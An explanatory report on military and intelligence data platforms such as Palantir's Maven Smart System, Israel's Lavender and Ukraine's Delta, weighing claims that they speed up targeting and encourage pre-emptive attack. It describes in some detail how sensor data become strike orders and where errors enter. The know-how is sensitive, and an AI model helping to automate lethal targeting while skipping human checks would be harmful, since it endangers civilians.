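# Military and intelligence data platforms and the concern that they encourage pre-emptive attack

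## What are these platforms, and what is pre-emption?

Military and intelligence data platforms are software systems that gather records from many sensors and databases, combine them into one picture of a place or a war, and suggest what their users might do next. The best known come from Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells to the US armed forces, intelligence agencies and allied governments. Armed forces want such software because modern surveillance produces far more material than people can read or watch. Critics worry that it rushes its users and makes it easier to attack based on a prediction.

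### Awareness, pictures and advice

Makers and buyers usually describe the benefit of these platforms as better situational awareness. Early definitions of the term concerned fighter pilots. Most later writers adopted the 1988 definition by Mica Endsley, a researcher on how people work with machines. It has three levels: perceiving the things that are present, comprehending what they mean, and "the projection of their status in the near future". For example, an analyst might perceive twelve vehicles beside a road in a drone image, comprehend that they are an artillery battery on its way to a firing position, and project that the battery will be able to shell a town by nightfall.

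Prediction was part of situation awareness before Endsley defined it. *A Theory of Situation Assessment* lists a 1982 definition by Tolk and Keether, which requires a pilot to be able to envision the "current and future disposition" of friendly and hostile aircraft. McKinnon's 1986 definition requires the pilot to know other flights' intentions and which pieces of this knowledge are missing. Endsley's wording doesn't require knowing what is missing, which is unfortunate because a display made by software can look complete when it is not.

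The Pentagon's definition of a common operating picture, quoted in Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003), was "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". An identical display helps commands plan together, but if one label on the map is wrong, every command sees the same error. An official told Nextgov that the Pentagon would rather have its people examine different material and then pool what they had seen.

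The display relies on data fusion, which combines records from different sensors and databases into one account of an object or person. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary for an American military research panel, describes the steps. Software first aligns the raw data so that every report uses the same clock, map and units. It then works out which reports concern the same thing, for instance whether a vehicle filmed at noon and a radio signal detected ten minutes later belong to the same truck. Some methods keep several possible answers and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as reports arrive. If the evidence makes two trucks too unlikely, the system drops that answer and shows one truck on the map.

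White also divided the products of fusion into levels. Level 1 gives an object's position and identity, Level 2 gives its relations to other objects and the behaviour of the hostile force, and Level 3 is a threat assessment, which estimates what that force could destroy and what it intends. Radar can measure a truck's position, but a person or a machine has to infer the driver's orders.

A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, defines these systems in *Algorithms of war* (2023) to include AI tools that display or analyse data and in some cases make recommendations, "even predictions". In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) place these tools in the loop that the American colonel John Boyd drew for combat decisions: observe,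 orient, decide, act. The software helps people observe and orient by building a picture of the situation, and helps them decide by ranking courses of action. Their example is Palantir's MetaConstellation, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and even social media posts. Palantir says it alerts users when conditions they have chosen occur. Wood and colleagues add that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without much scrutiny.

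The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system leaves that act to a person. Wood and colleagues insist on such distinctions because a criticism of one kind of military system does not always apply to another, and an argument against "killer robots" is not by itself an argument against software that makes recommendations. The distinction is less clear in practice, however, because an officer may approve a recommendation after an hour's thought or by reflex, and both are formally human decisions.

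### Where the platforms came from

Wood and colleagues date decision-support software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees that experts had to write out. Machine learning has since let developers train systems on large datasets instead.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made it urgent to join up government data. In *Why We Built Palantir*, Lonsdale recalls that the United States was spending tens of billions of dollars on gathering data while many of its IT projects ran years late or hundreds of millions of dollars over budget. Lonsdale helped start Palantir, so he is not a neutral source on its rivals' failings. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded the company in 2003, and SecurityWeek reports that In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, provided seed money. The first customers were American intelligence agencies, which wanted help with counterterrorism.

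Palantir's main product for such customers is Gotham. Government Technology's *Palantir Reveals Business Details Before Going Public* lists its tools, including a graph that shows how data points relate (a suspect's activities over time, for example), a viewer that matches video to maps, and an AI program that looks for patterns in large data sets. These are tools for investigators, but Palantir now pitches Gotham more broadly. In its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, the company says Gotham lets users "see, understand, and act in the modern battlespace". Seeing and understanding correspond to Endsley's perception and comprehension, but Palantir's third term is action instead of projection. A sales phrase is weak evidence, though this one does indicate what the customer is paying for.

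Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that combined this kind of software with modern AI, began on 26 April 2017, when Bob Work, the deputy secretary of defense, issued the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). In it he wrote that the department had to "move much faster" in adopting AI. According to Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017), the team's first job was limited to developing software to sort drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it.

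Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It went on to build the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the US military now uses for intelligence, targeting and command. *The Datafication of War* (Croft, 2025), a briefing for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls Maven an "AI weapon-building initiative". In MSS, a user can pick a target, compare the means of striking it and order the strike, so the description fits MSS better than it fits the video-sorting of 2017.

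### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A pre-emptive attack aims to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is about to happen, while a preventive attack aims to stop a threat that may arise later. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, attributes pre-emptive attacks to a desire to strike first rather than second, and preventive attacks to a desire to fight sooner rather than later.

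The standard example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. Israel expected a coordinated assault by its neighbours and devastated their air forces first. RAND regards this as arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war of the previous hundred years. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 was preventive, because Israel feared a weapon that Iraq might one day have, not an imminent attack. But the raid also had some of the urgency more typical of pre-emption, because Israeli leaders believed that their chance to stop the programme was closing. RAND calls both kinds of attack "anticipatory attack".

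Politicians have further confused the terms. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for strikes against threats that were not yet imminent, and the American and British governments described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as pre-emptive, though by the older definitions it was a preventive war. This looser usage persists, and much of what people fear when they say that data platforms encourage "pre-emptive" attack is, strictly speaking, prevention. The difference matters legally because an attack on an enemy who is about to strike is much easier to justify under international law than an attack on one who might strike some day.

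The distinction between pre-emptive and preventive attack also affects what a government has to know. When it considers a pre-emptive attack, the enemy's forces already exist, and the hard question is whether they are preparing for an assault, a feint or a defence. For a preventive attack, it has to forecast what an adversary will be able and willing to do years later. Cameras and radars record "easily visible objects and actions", and RAND warns that in both cases intentions are difficult to deduce from observing these.

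The concern about these platforms applies at two levels. Soldiers may strike a particular person or building because data suggest that an attack will come from there, or a government may start a war because data suggest that an enemy is going to attack. RAND similarly distinguishes "operational preemption", which means acting first within a war already under way, from the decision to open hostilities, which belongs to national leaders. Both occurred in Iraq in 2003, when allied air forces targeted Iraqi communications to prevent the leadership from ordering missile or chemical attacks, during an invasion that was itself preventive. The level does not depend on the number of people killed. RAND treats the 1990 assassination of Gerald Bull, who was developing a "supergun" for Iraq, as a strategic act, although it killed one man and led to no war.

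Evidence about how a targeting cell makes decisions cannot be assumed to apply to a cabinet, or the reverse. The two consist of different people working at different speeds, and a cabinet can also use diplomacy and deterrence.

### What critics and defenders claim

The concern is that these platforms leave less time for judgement, make predictions look like facts, and increase the reward for striking first. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

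Nobody disputes that the platforms are meant to be fast. Croft traces this ambition to Andrew Marshall, head of a think tank inside the Pentagon. At the end of the Cold War, Marshall foresaw that networks of sensors and weapons would speed up the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Critics fear that a faster cycle leaves less time for human judgement. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) holds that the way these systems function "challenges the human's ability to exercise judgement". Wood and colleagues describe some suspected mechanisms. The way a screen presents the options may influence the user's choice. Users may show automation bias, following the machine's advice when they could have noticed it was wrong. They may also feel drawn to act rather than wait.

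Defenders reply that the time saved is clerical time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. By those figures, a 100-minute job would include 97 minutes of gathering and 3 of analysis. If software cut the gathering to 7 minutes, the team could double its analysis to 6 minutes and still finish in 13. CSIS accordingly argues that MSS can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But Cukor's percentages are his recollection, and CSIS offers no measurement of judgement quality. The example shows that faster work can allow more time for thought, but commanders decide whether to use the saved time that way or to pursue more targets.

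Fusing data from different sources can make predictions look like facts. A map may give the same sort of label to an object that a camera saw and one that software inferred, without showing the alternatives that were discarded. A forecast of what someone will do next can look just as certain. The ICRC lists "human over-reliance on the system's outputs" among the risks of decision support. Defenders point out that a label in MSS is a proposal, which analysts remain responsible for checking, and that they can do so by switching between types of sensor on the same screen. Before MSS, according to CSIS, analysts might work from printouts collected from terminals in different places, an arrangement that also left plenty of room for error. Defenders also expect better information to make force more accurate. The ICRC acknowledged in a 2025 submission to the United Nations that decision support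 "may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm" if people design and use it appropriately.

The claim about the reward for striking first bears most directly on the outbreak of war. In RAND's analysis, the appeal of an anticipatory attack depends on how certain the enemy's attack seems and how much the attacker would gain by going first. A platform might increase both, since assessments displayed with high confidence could make the threat seem more certain, and faster, more complete targeting could make the first strike more effective. These platforms are built to find targets, and RAND judged that intelligence about targets would be the greatest constraint on preventive attacks against nuclear threats.

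A defender of these platforms can use the same reasoning to argue that they discourage pre-emptive attack. RAND names imperfect intelligence as one of the two main sources of uncertainty about whether an enemy will attack, and better intelligence may just as well show that no attack is coming. If one is coming, early warning leaves time for measures short of war. In late 1994, when Iraqi forces moved threateningly towards Kuwait, the United States rushed troops to the Persian Gulf to deter an invasion and did not attack first.

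## How does the Maven Smart System turn data into a strike?

The Maven Smart System (MSS) puts the whole targeting cycle on one screen, so a user can go from marking a satellite image to ordering a strike without changing software. Outsiders know it mainly from demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS has read. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference in March 2026. He had earlier led Project Maven, so he was partly presenting his own work. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official called the video of the demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not show everything the platform does.

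### From a sensor to a target

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher stops beside a warehouse. A drone films it, a radar satellite passes overhead, and a listening post picks up a radio nearby. MSS collects all three reports. In 2024 the system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes that figure from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Industry sources told CSIS the number has since grown significantly.

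People shape the data before it reaches MSS by choosing where to point the sensors and by keeping records of what is at each location, so the system can contain an error before a sensor detects the truck. If an old database lists the warehouse as an army depot, although a furniture company moved in years ago, MSS will display a depot. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Central Command traced the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, to similarly outdated maps in its preliminary assessment.

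The software then has to combine the separate reports into one object. Palantir calls its data model the "ontology". A conventional database might keep video detections in one table and radio intercepts in another. The ontology represents things a soldier would recognise, such as a truck, a building or a unit. It records each object's properties, such as its position and type, and its links to other objects, and defines what a user may do with it. Palantir's Andrew Locke gave reporters an example, which appears in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). American commanders have struggled to see where their own units are because the location data come from several sources. Maven fuses the data on one map and can then attach other datasets to each unit.

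An analyst can check a match by opening the reports behind it, but a false match is hard to notice. For example, the vehicle by the warehouse might be a water tanker, and the radio might belong to a missile crew two streets away. If the software joins the two, it will attribute the crew's signal to the tanker, and anyone who looks up the tanker will see seemingly consistent evidence from two kinds of sensor.

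Computer vision software, which has learned to recognise objects in images, draws yellow boxes around possible targets. It is meant to clear a backlog of images. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Stanley argues for automation on the grounds that people who stare at screens for 16 hours "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things".

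The algorithm can wrongly put a box around a water tanker, and it can also miss a real launcher. Analysts are less likely to catch a missed launcher, because they use the boxes to decide where to look. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed much of MSS, noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. These soldiers knew the system well and had direct access to its developers, which most users do not have.

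A person then has to accept or reject the label. In Stanley's demonstration, "left click, right click, left click" was enough to create a detection and move it into a workflow, though this does not show how much thought the person gave the decision. In the corps's exercises, according to Probasco, soldiers also have to determine the target's location, filter out anything that is not a lawful and valid target, and rank the rest by priority.

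Validation is meant to remove errors, but it makes the errors it misses more credible. Once an analyst accepts the box, everyone later in the process sees the tanker as a target confirmed by a trained person rather than a guess by software, and has less reason to go back to the video.

### From a target to an order

MSS next uses a recommendation algorithm to propose and rank aircraft and other weapons that could reach the truck. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. A jet eight minutes away might rank above a rocket battery that needs twenty minutes, unless the jet is short of fuel. According to Stanley, the system also generates courses of action, which cover the direction of attack and the munitions to use.

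The ranking depends on what other units have reported about themselves, so an old fuel reading can put the wrong aircraft at the top. The software also ranks the options without checking that the target was identified correctly. If the truck is a water tanker, the software will still find the quickest way to destroy it. None of the criteria that CSIS names measures expected harm to civilians, although CSIS reports that the interface shows where civilian populations are. A commander has to weigh that harm, and can reject every option on the list.

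The request then goes up the chain of command, a person approves it, and the order goes to the unit that will fire. How much human work remains after approval depends on how an armed force sets up the software. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, recounts that Palantir representatives described a highly automated version to the defence publisher Janes. Once an operator approves a target, the platform can send a message over Link 16, a military data network, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to release the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, said that a human stays in the loop and that the military decides how far to automate, within legal bounds.

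In this arrangement, the pilot is the last person who can prevent a mistake but may not have seen any of the evidence. If the launcher has driven away since the drone filmed it and a delivery van is now parked there, the pilot's coordinates will still look correct.

The former official who criticised the video drew a related distinction in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The official considered a platform that gives people a shared picture fundamentally different from one that exercises command and control, and worried that the Pentagon might start targeting directly from MSS, which until then had come up with targets and handed them "over to humans for review".

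After the strike, drones and other sensors film the result, a person assesses the damage, and MSS stores the assessment. Klare adds that the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. It is easier to see on camera that a truck is burning than to see what it was carrying. If nobody rechecks the original identification, a tanker mistaken for a launcher may enter the records as a destroyed launcher. Analysts may then conclude that the enemy keeps launchers in that district and look for more there.

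### What language models add

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let people query MSS in ordinary language. Palantir connects them to MSS through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). An analyst might ask which vehicles have visited the warehouse this month, read a summary, and then ask for three ways to stop the launcher from firing. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that the models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. He also said that they help analysts interpret what an adversary intends, which is a much bigger step than detecting a truck in an image.

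Much of the public evidence for these functions shows what Palantir offers rather than what soldiers use. The company's 2023 video of an analyst talking to an AI assistant depicted an imaginary battle and features that it still planned to build. Its unpublished documents describe separate tools for asking questions about uploaded files, building assistants, and creating new functions without writing code, as well as a library that helps officials work out which intelligence they may share with allies. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir showed an AI agent taking in detections from drone sensors and recommending next steps. These demonstrations are not records of operations, but CSIS considers them consistent with Batir's account.

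Stanley made the most specific official claim about wartime use in a court declaration. He stated that Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had worked through MSS to enable American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in the first four days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The declaration was attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), which asked the court to dismiss an air pollution lawsuit against xAI. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, had sued the company over the gas turbines that power its data centres.

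Terrill (2026) points out in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok. Stanley did disclose that MSS users process nearly two billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. He put the total at up to six million pages. Because he listed recruitment and readiness as well as targeting among Grok's purposes, the total does not show how much of the work concerned strikes.

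His claim is also hard to reconcile with other accounts. CSIS wrote after the war began that Anthropic's models had powered the language features of MSS "to date" and that it was unclear which other companies' models would become available. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* (2026) notes that the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Anthropic's Claude in operations linked to Iran, despite breaking with the company. Perhaps both models were running in the first four days of the war. But the government had a reason to emphasise Grok in a case about Grok's electricity, and the declaration is weak evidence that the strikes depended on Grok.

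### What the performance claims measure

The best-known claim about the efficiency of MSS comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. According to MeriTalk (2024), General John Cogbill of the corps told a conference that the original purpose was to use AI to identify potential targets over a broad area and pass them digitally to a shooter. The exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers took part alongside soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles.

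Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American military history. If the comparison is sound, the software cut the staff needed by a factor of about a hundred.

Her evidence comes from interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and a visit to one development exercise. She does not attribute quotations to named interviewees, and she omits operational details because the system is in use. She compares the cells without saying how many targets each handled, how long it took or how often it was wrong. The conditions also differed, since the Iraq cell faced a live enemy among real civilians. The comparison is good evidence that a small team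 can process many targets, but it does not establish that the team chose them as well as the Iraq cell did.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. A cell of 20 people making all of them would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each. That might be plenty of time to dismiss an obvious farm tractor, but it would not be enough to work out who is inside a building.

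Stanley's favourite figure is that MSS replaced "eight or nine systems", between which people used to move detections by hand. By September 2026 he was putting the number at "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Replacing that many systems is a real convenience, but the number does not measure time saved or mistakes avoided. The old arrangement also had an accidental advantage, because each transfer made somebody look at the target again.

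American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to military statements that Defense One (2026) compiled. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before MSS, but it does not give the earlier figure or explain how it made the comparison. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither source defines speed in a way that an outsider could check.

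General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the first day differently. In IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, he describes the campaign as the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets. Planners who selected a headquarters building in 2024 would not need software to find it in 2026. MSS may have helped assign weapons to 1,000 known places, but a first-day total cannot measure how quickly the system turns a new detection into a strike.

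Later totals mix prepared targets with new ones. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave about 6,000 targets struck in the first 13 days. CENTCOM reported more than 11,000 by 28 March, the 29th day, and more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th. That is about 460 targets a day in the first 13 days, 310 in the next 16 and 220 in the last nine. The pace fell by about half while the same software was available. Commanders may have run short of targets or munitions, or wanted fewer strikes, and any of these would affect the total more than the speed of a recommendation algorithm.

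Stanley nevertheless credited Maven with helping the military hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. "That's using AI at scale," he told a conference in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Nobody has published the share of those targets that MSS found, the share that planners had already listed, or the number that analysts rejected. A target counted as hit may not have been destroyed or correctly identified. The White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. It maintained that every target was a legitimate military one, but reporters found destroyed civilian facilities.

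### How MSS spread through the US military

When Google left Project Maven in 2018, many other companies stayed or joined. Probasco counts at least 21 software and AI firms that helped develop MSS for Scarlet Dragon, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and IBM. Her interviewees put the number as high as 70. Palantir's platform brought their products together. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year, $480 million contract to offer MSS to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands, which direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

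MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the same September conference that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 after the Iran war began. Palantir has claimed that the number of users doubles every six months. The growth up to January fits that rate, and the next doubling took at most eight months.

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war began, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make MSS a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, which makes it much harder to abandon. In his memo, Feinberg also moved control of MSS from the NGA to Stanley's office and promised rigorous testing and clear accountability. He wanted MSS to support a larger plan to connect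 every American sensor, weapon and commander in one network.

Probasco told DefenseScoop that the new status would mainly signal to the armed services that they should start organising training and maintenance. The system had reached tens of thousands of people without formalised training. She also worried that the change might stifle a product that had grown so fast because it had "very little structure", though people concerned about targeting errors would welcome some structure.

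Funding has grown faster than the number of users. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to spend $103 million in 2025 and $240 million in 2026 on the budget line for this kind of command software, and has asked for more than $2 billion for 2027. The Pentagon expects to request at least $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that more than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would expand access to MSS. CSIS gives a total of $2.3 billion, which includes the Joint Fires Network, a companion system for managing battles.

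The budget documents justify the increase as a move from "fragmented deployments" to software that all the services share. By early August 2026 the Pentagon had put an army colonel, Molly Solsbury, in charge of the programme. Unnamed sources told DefenseScoop that the department had disclosed very little about its progress towards shared software, and a Pentagon official would not confirm that all the commands had access to the newest tools.

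MSS has since spread well beyond targeting. In September, Stanley said that it also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves, on any network a person can access. Its previous licence had covered only selected units on one secret network. About 5,500 marines had used MSS in the month before an August training event, and the corps now files its routine situation reports through a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of the 100,000 users may therefore never handle a target, but they add records to a system that other people use to select targets. A clerk who enters the wrong grid reference for a supply depot may not know who will read it. The newest adopter is the Coast Guard, which included MSS in an updated modernisation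 plan in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

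## How do Israel, Ukraine, Britain and NATO use such platforms?

Other armed forces use software much like MSS, but for different decisions. Israel has used it to choose people and buildings in Gaza to bomb. Ukraine uses it to direct fire at invading forces. NATO uses it to watch an army that might invade, and Britain is still building its system. These uses differ so much in what the software has to estimate and in the consequences of a mistake that evidence from Gaza does not automatically apply to a NATO headquarters.

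### Israel

Israel's campaign in Gaza followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, which Israeli intelligence had failed to foresee. The Israeli army's two best-known targeting systems are Gospel, which suggests buildings and other structures to bomb, and Lavender, which marks people. According to The Conversation, the Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2023 that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

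The most detailed account of Lavender also comes from +972. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They described software that learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looks for those characteristics in surveillance data on almost everyone in Gaza, and rates each person from 1 to 100. A high rating means that someone resembles known members of the groups' military wings, not that the person is about to attack.

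Abraham also identified the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, as the author of a pseudonymous 2021 book that proposes such a machine. The book describes humans as a bottleneck in finding and approving targets. It suggests clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. These clues become weaker in a war because displaced families also change address often.

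+972 Magazine reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Abraham's sources said that before the army approved Lavender for wide use, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 percent correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong to either group, even by the army's definition of a member.

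One officer quoted by Longreads (2024) said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and described spending about "20 seconds" on each target. The check was mainly to confirm that the target was male. It would catch the error if a militant's sister was now carrying his phone, but not if his brother was. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

According to a summary on Nordot, the officers also said the army was prepared to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to hit a low-level Hamas member, and that the limit for a commander could be as high as 100. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when people Lavender had marked came home, often to their families, so an error in the rating could kill a whole household.

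The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that its procedures required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

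Later reporting disputes the claim about review time in particular. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post and call it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. They conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. But they make the point in a footnote to a study of American cadets and give no alternative figure for review time. Abraham's figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer's description of a personal routine, which is good evidence that some reviews were that short but does not establish the average.

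The software rates people, and a commander decides how high a rating makes someone a target. One of Abraham's sources said the number of people marked kept changing with this decision. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers, although the algorithm was no worse than before. Commanders also decided that low-ranking members were worth bombing, and they set how many bystanders could die and how much checking was enough.

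*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some scholars attribute the harm to the Israeli army's historical tolerance of Palestinian civilian deaths, while others argue that such software carries risks of its own. Both can be right, because permission to kill 15 bystanders for each target does far more damage when an army has 37,000 names than when its analysts can produce only a few hundred.

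According to Tollast and colleagues, Israel also "banks" targets before a conflict, in databases that use AI to track and update thousands of them. Analysts have weeks or months to check each target, but the information may be out of date by the time anyone uses it. A target bank helps a government respond to an attack, but it is just as useful to one that starts a war, as Israel and the United States did against Iran in February 2026.

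### Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta puts reports from drones, other sensors and military units on one shared map. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started it in 2016, and the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's name for its plan to connect every sensor, weapon and commander.) Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command* highlights two of Delta's modules, the digital map and a secure chat. Delta runs on laptops, tablets and phones, so a company commander near the front can use the same map as a general.

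If a drone crew films a Russian howitzer at the edge of a wood, the video streams into Delta, where an AI tool called Avengers may detect the gun automatically. Once the howitzer is on the map, other units can see it, and a headquarters can use Target Hub, Delta's module for planning and directing fire, to assign the target to an artillery battery or a drone team within range. A drone films the result, and the crew records the strike. Delta saves time mainly because, with a shared map, the crew doesn't have to report to its own headquarters and wait for it to find a battery and pass on the coordinates while the howitzer prepares to move.

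Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that troops add more than 8 million objects to its map each month and that DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. No staff could watch all that video, so detection software influences where people look, as it does in the United States. Since early 2026, a module called Mission Control has also managed drone flights and replaced two paper reporting forms.

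Confirmed drone strikes recorded in Delta rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Janes reports that in 2025 the defence minister put the figure at more than 2,000 targets destroyed a day, or about 60,000 a month. These totals are weak evidence about speed because they depend on how many drones Ukraine has and how many Russians are within reach, and the 2026 figures include Russian drones shot down. A bonus scheme also gives units a reason to record every hit, by awarding them points for confirmed strikes. The scheme could improve record-keeping but also draw crews towards targets that are easy to film and count.

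Palantir's role is harder to establish. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Reuters in February 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. heise online's *Palantir* (2026) also describes the company's AI tools as already tested there. But Delta and Avengers are Ukrainian systems, and the ministry's 2026 account of them does not mention Palantir. Ukraine may well use several products side by side, since soldiers also rely on a separate mapping program called Kropyva. Karp was judging his own company's importance, and he spoke before most of Delta's growth.

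Russia is already attacking Ukraine, so Ukrainian soldiers do not need software to predict an attack. They need to know what is at a certain place and whether it will still be there when a shell or drone arrives. This is much easier to work out than an enemy's intentions, and soldiers can often check it by sending a drone to look again. Even so, a wrong mark on the map can waste ammunition, kill civilians in an occupied village or bring fire down on Ukrainian troops.

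A defensive war can include pre-emptive strikes. CSIS connects Ukraine's software with long-range attacks such as the one in July 2024 on Olenya, an air base roughly 1,200 miles to the north that Russia has used for bombers that launch missiles at Ukraine. Destroying a bomber on the ground before its next mission is what RAND calls operational pre-emption, and it has no bearing on who started the war.

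### NATO

NATO bought its own version of Maven, MSS NATO, in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months from setting out the requirement to acquiring the system, which was among the fastest in NATO's history, according to DefenseScoop. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, and that a security board had cleared it for the alliance's classified network. This meant that the software had met the command's requirements, but NATO still had to extend it to all the subordinate headquarters.

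Officials describe the purpose of Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO) in different ways. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of NATO's joint headquarters, told Janes in March 2026 that it was meant to improve "situational understanding and decision making". Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, describes a broader ambition in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, which is to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain". His team of eight had integrated 15 systems into MSS NATO by the time the article appeared.

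NATO's use of Palantir software to monitor Russian forces is the use closest to the concern about pre-emption. RBC-Ukraine's *НАТО включає штучний інтелект Palantir для моніторингу російських військ* (2026) summarises a report in The Times. In the report's example, if units of Russia's 76th Guards Air Assault Division began moving closer to Estonia, the software would detect this and pass the information on. The software is also meant to warn commanders of threats and identify possible targets in case of war.

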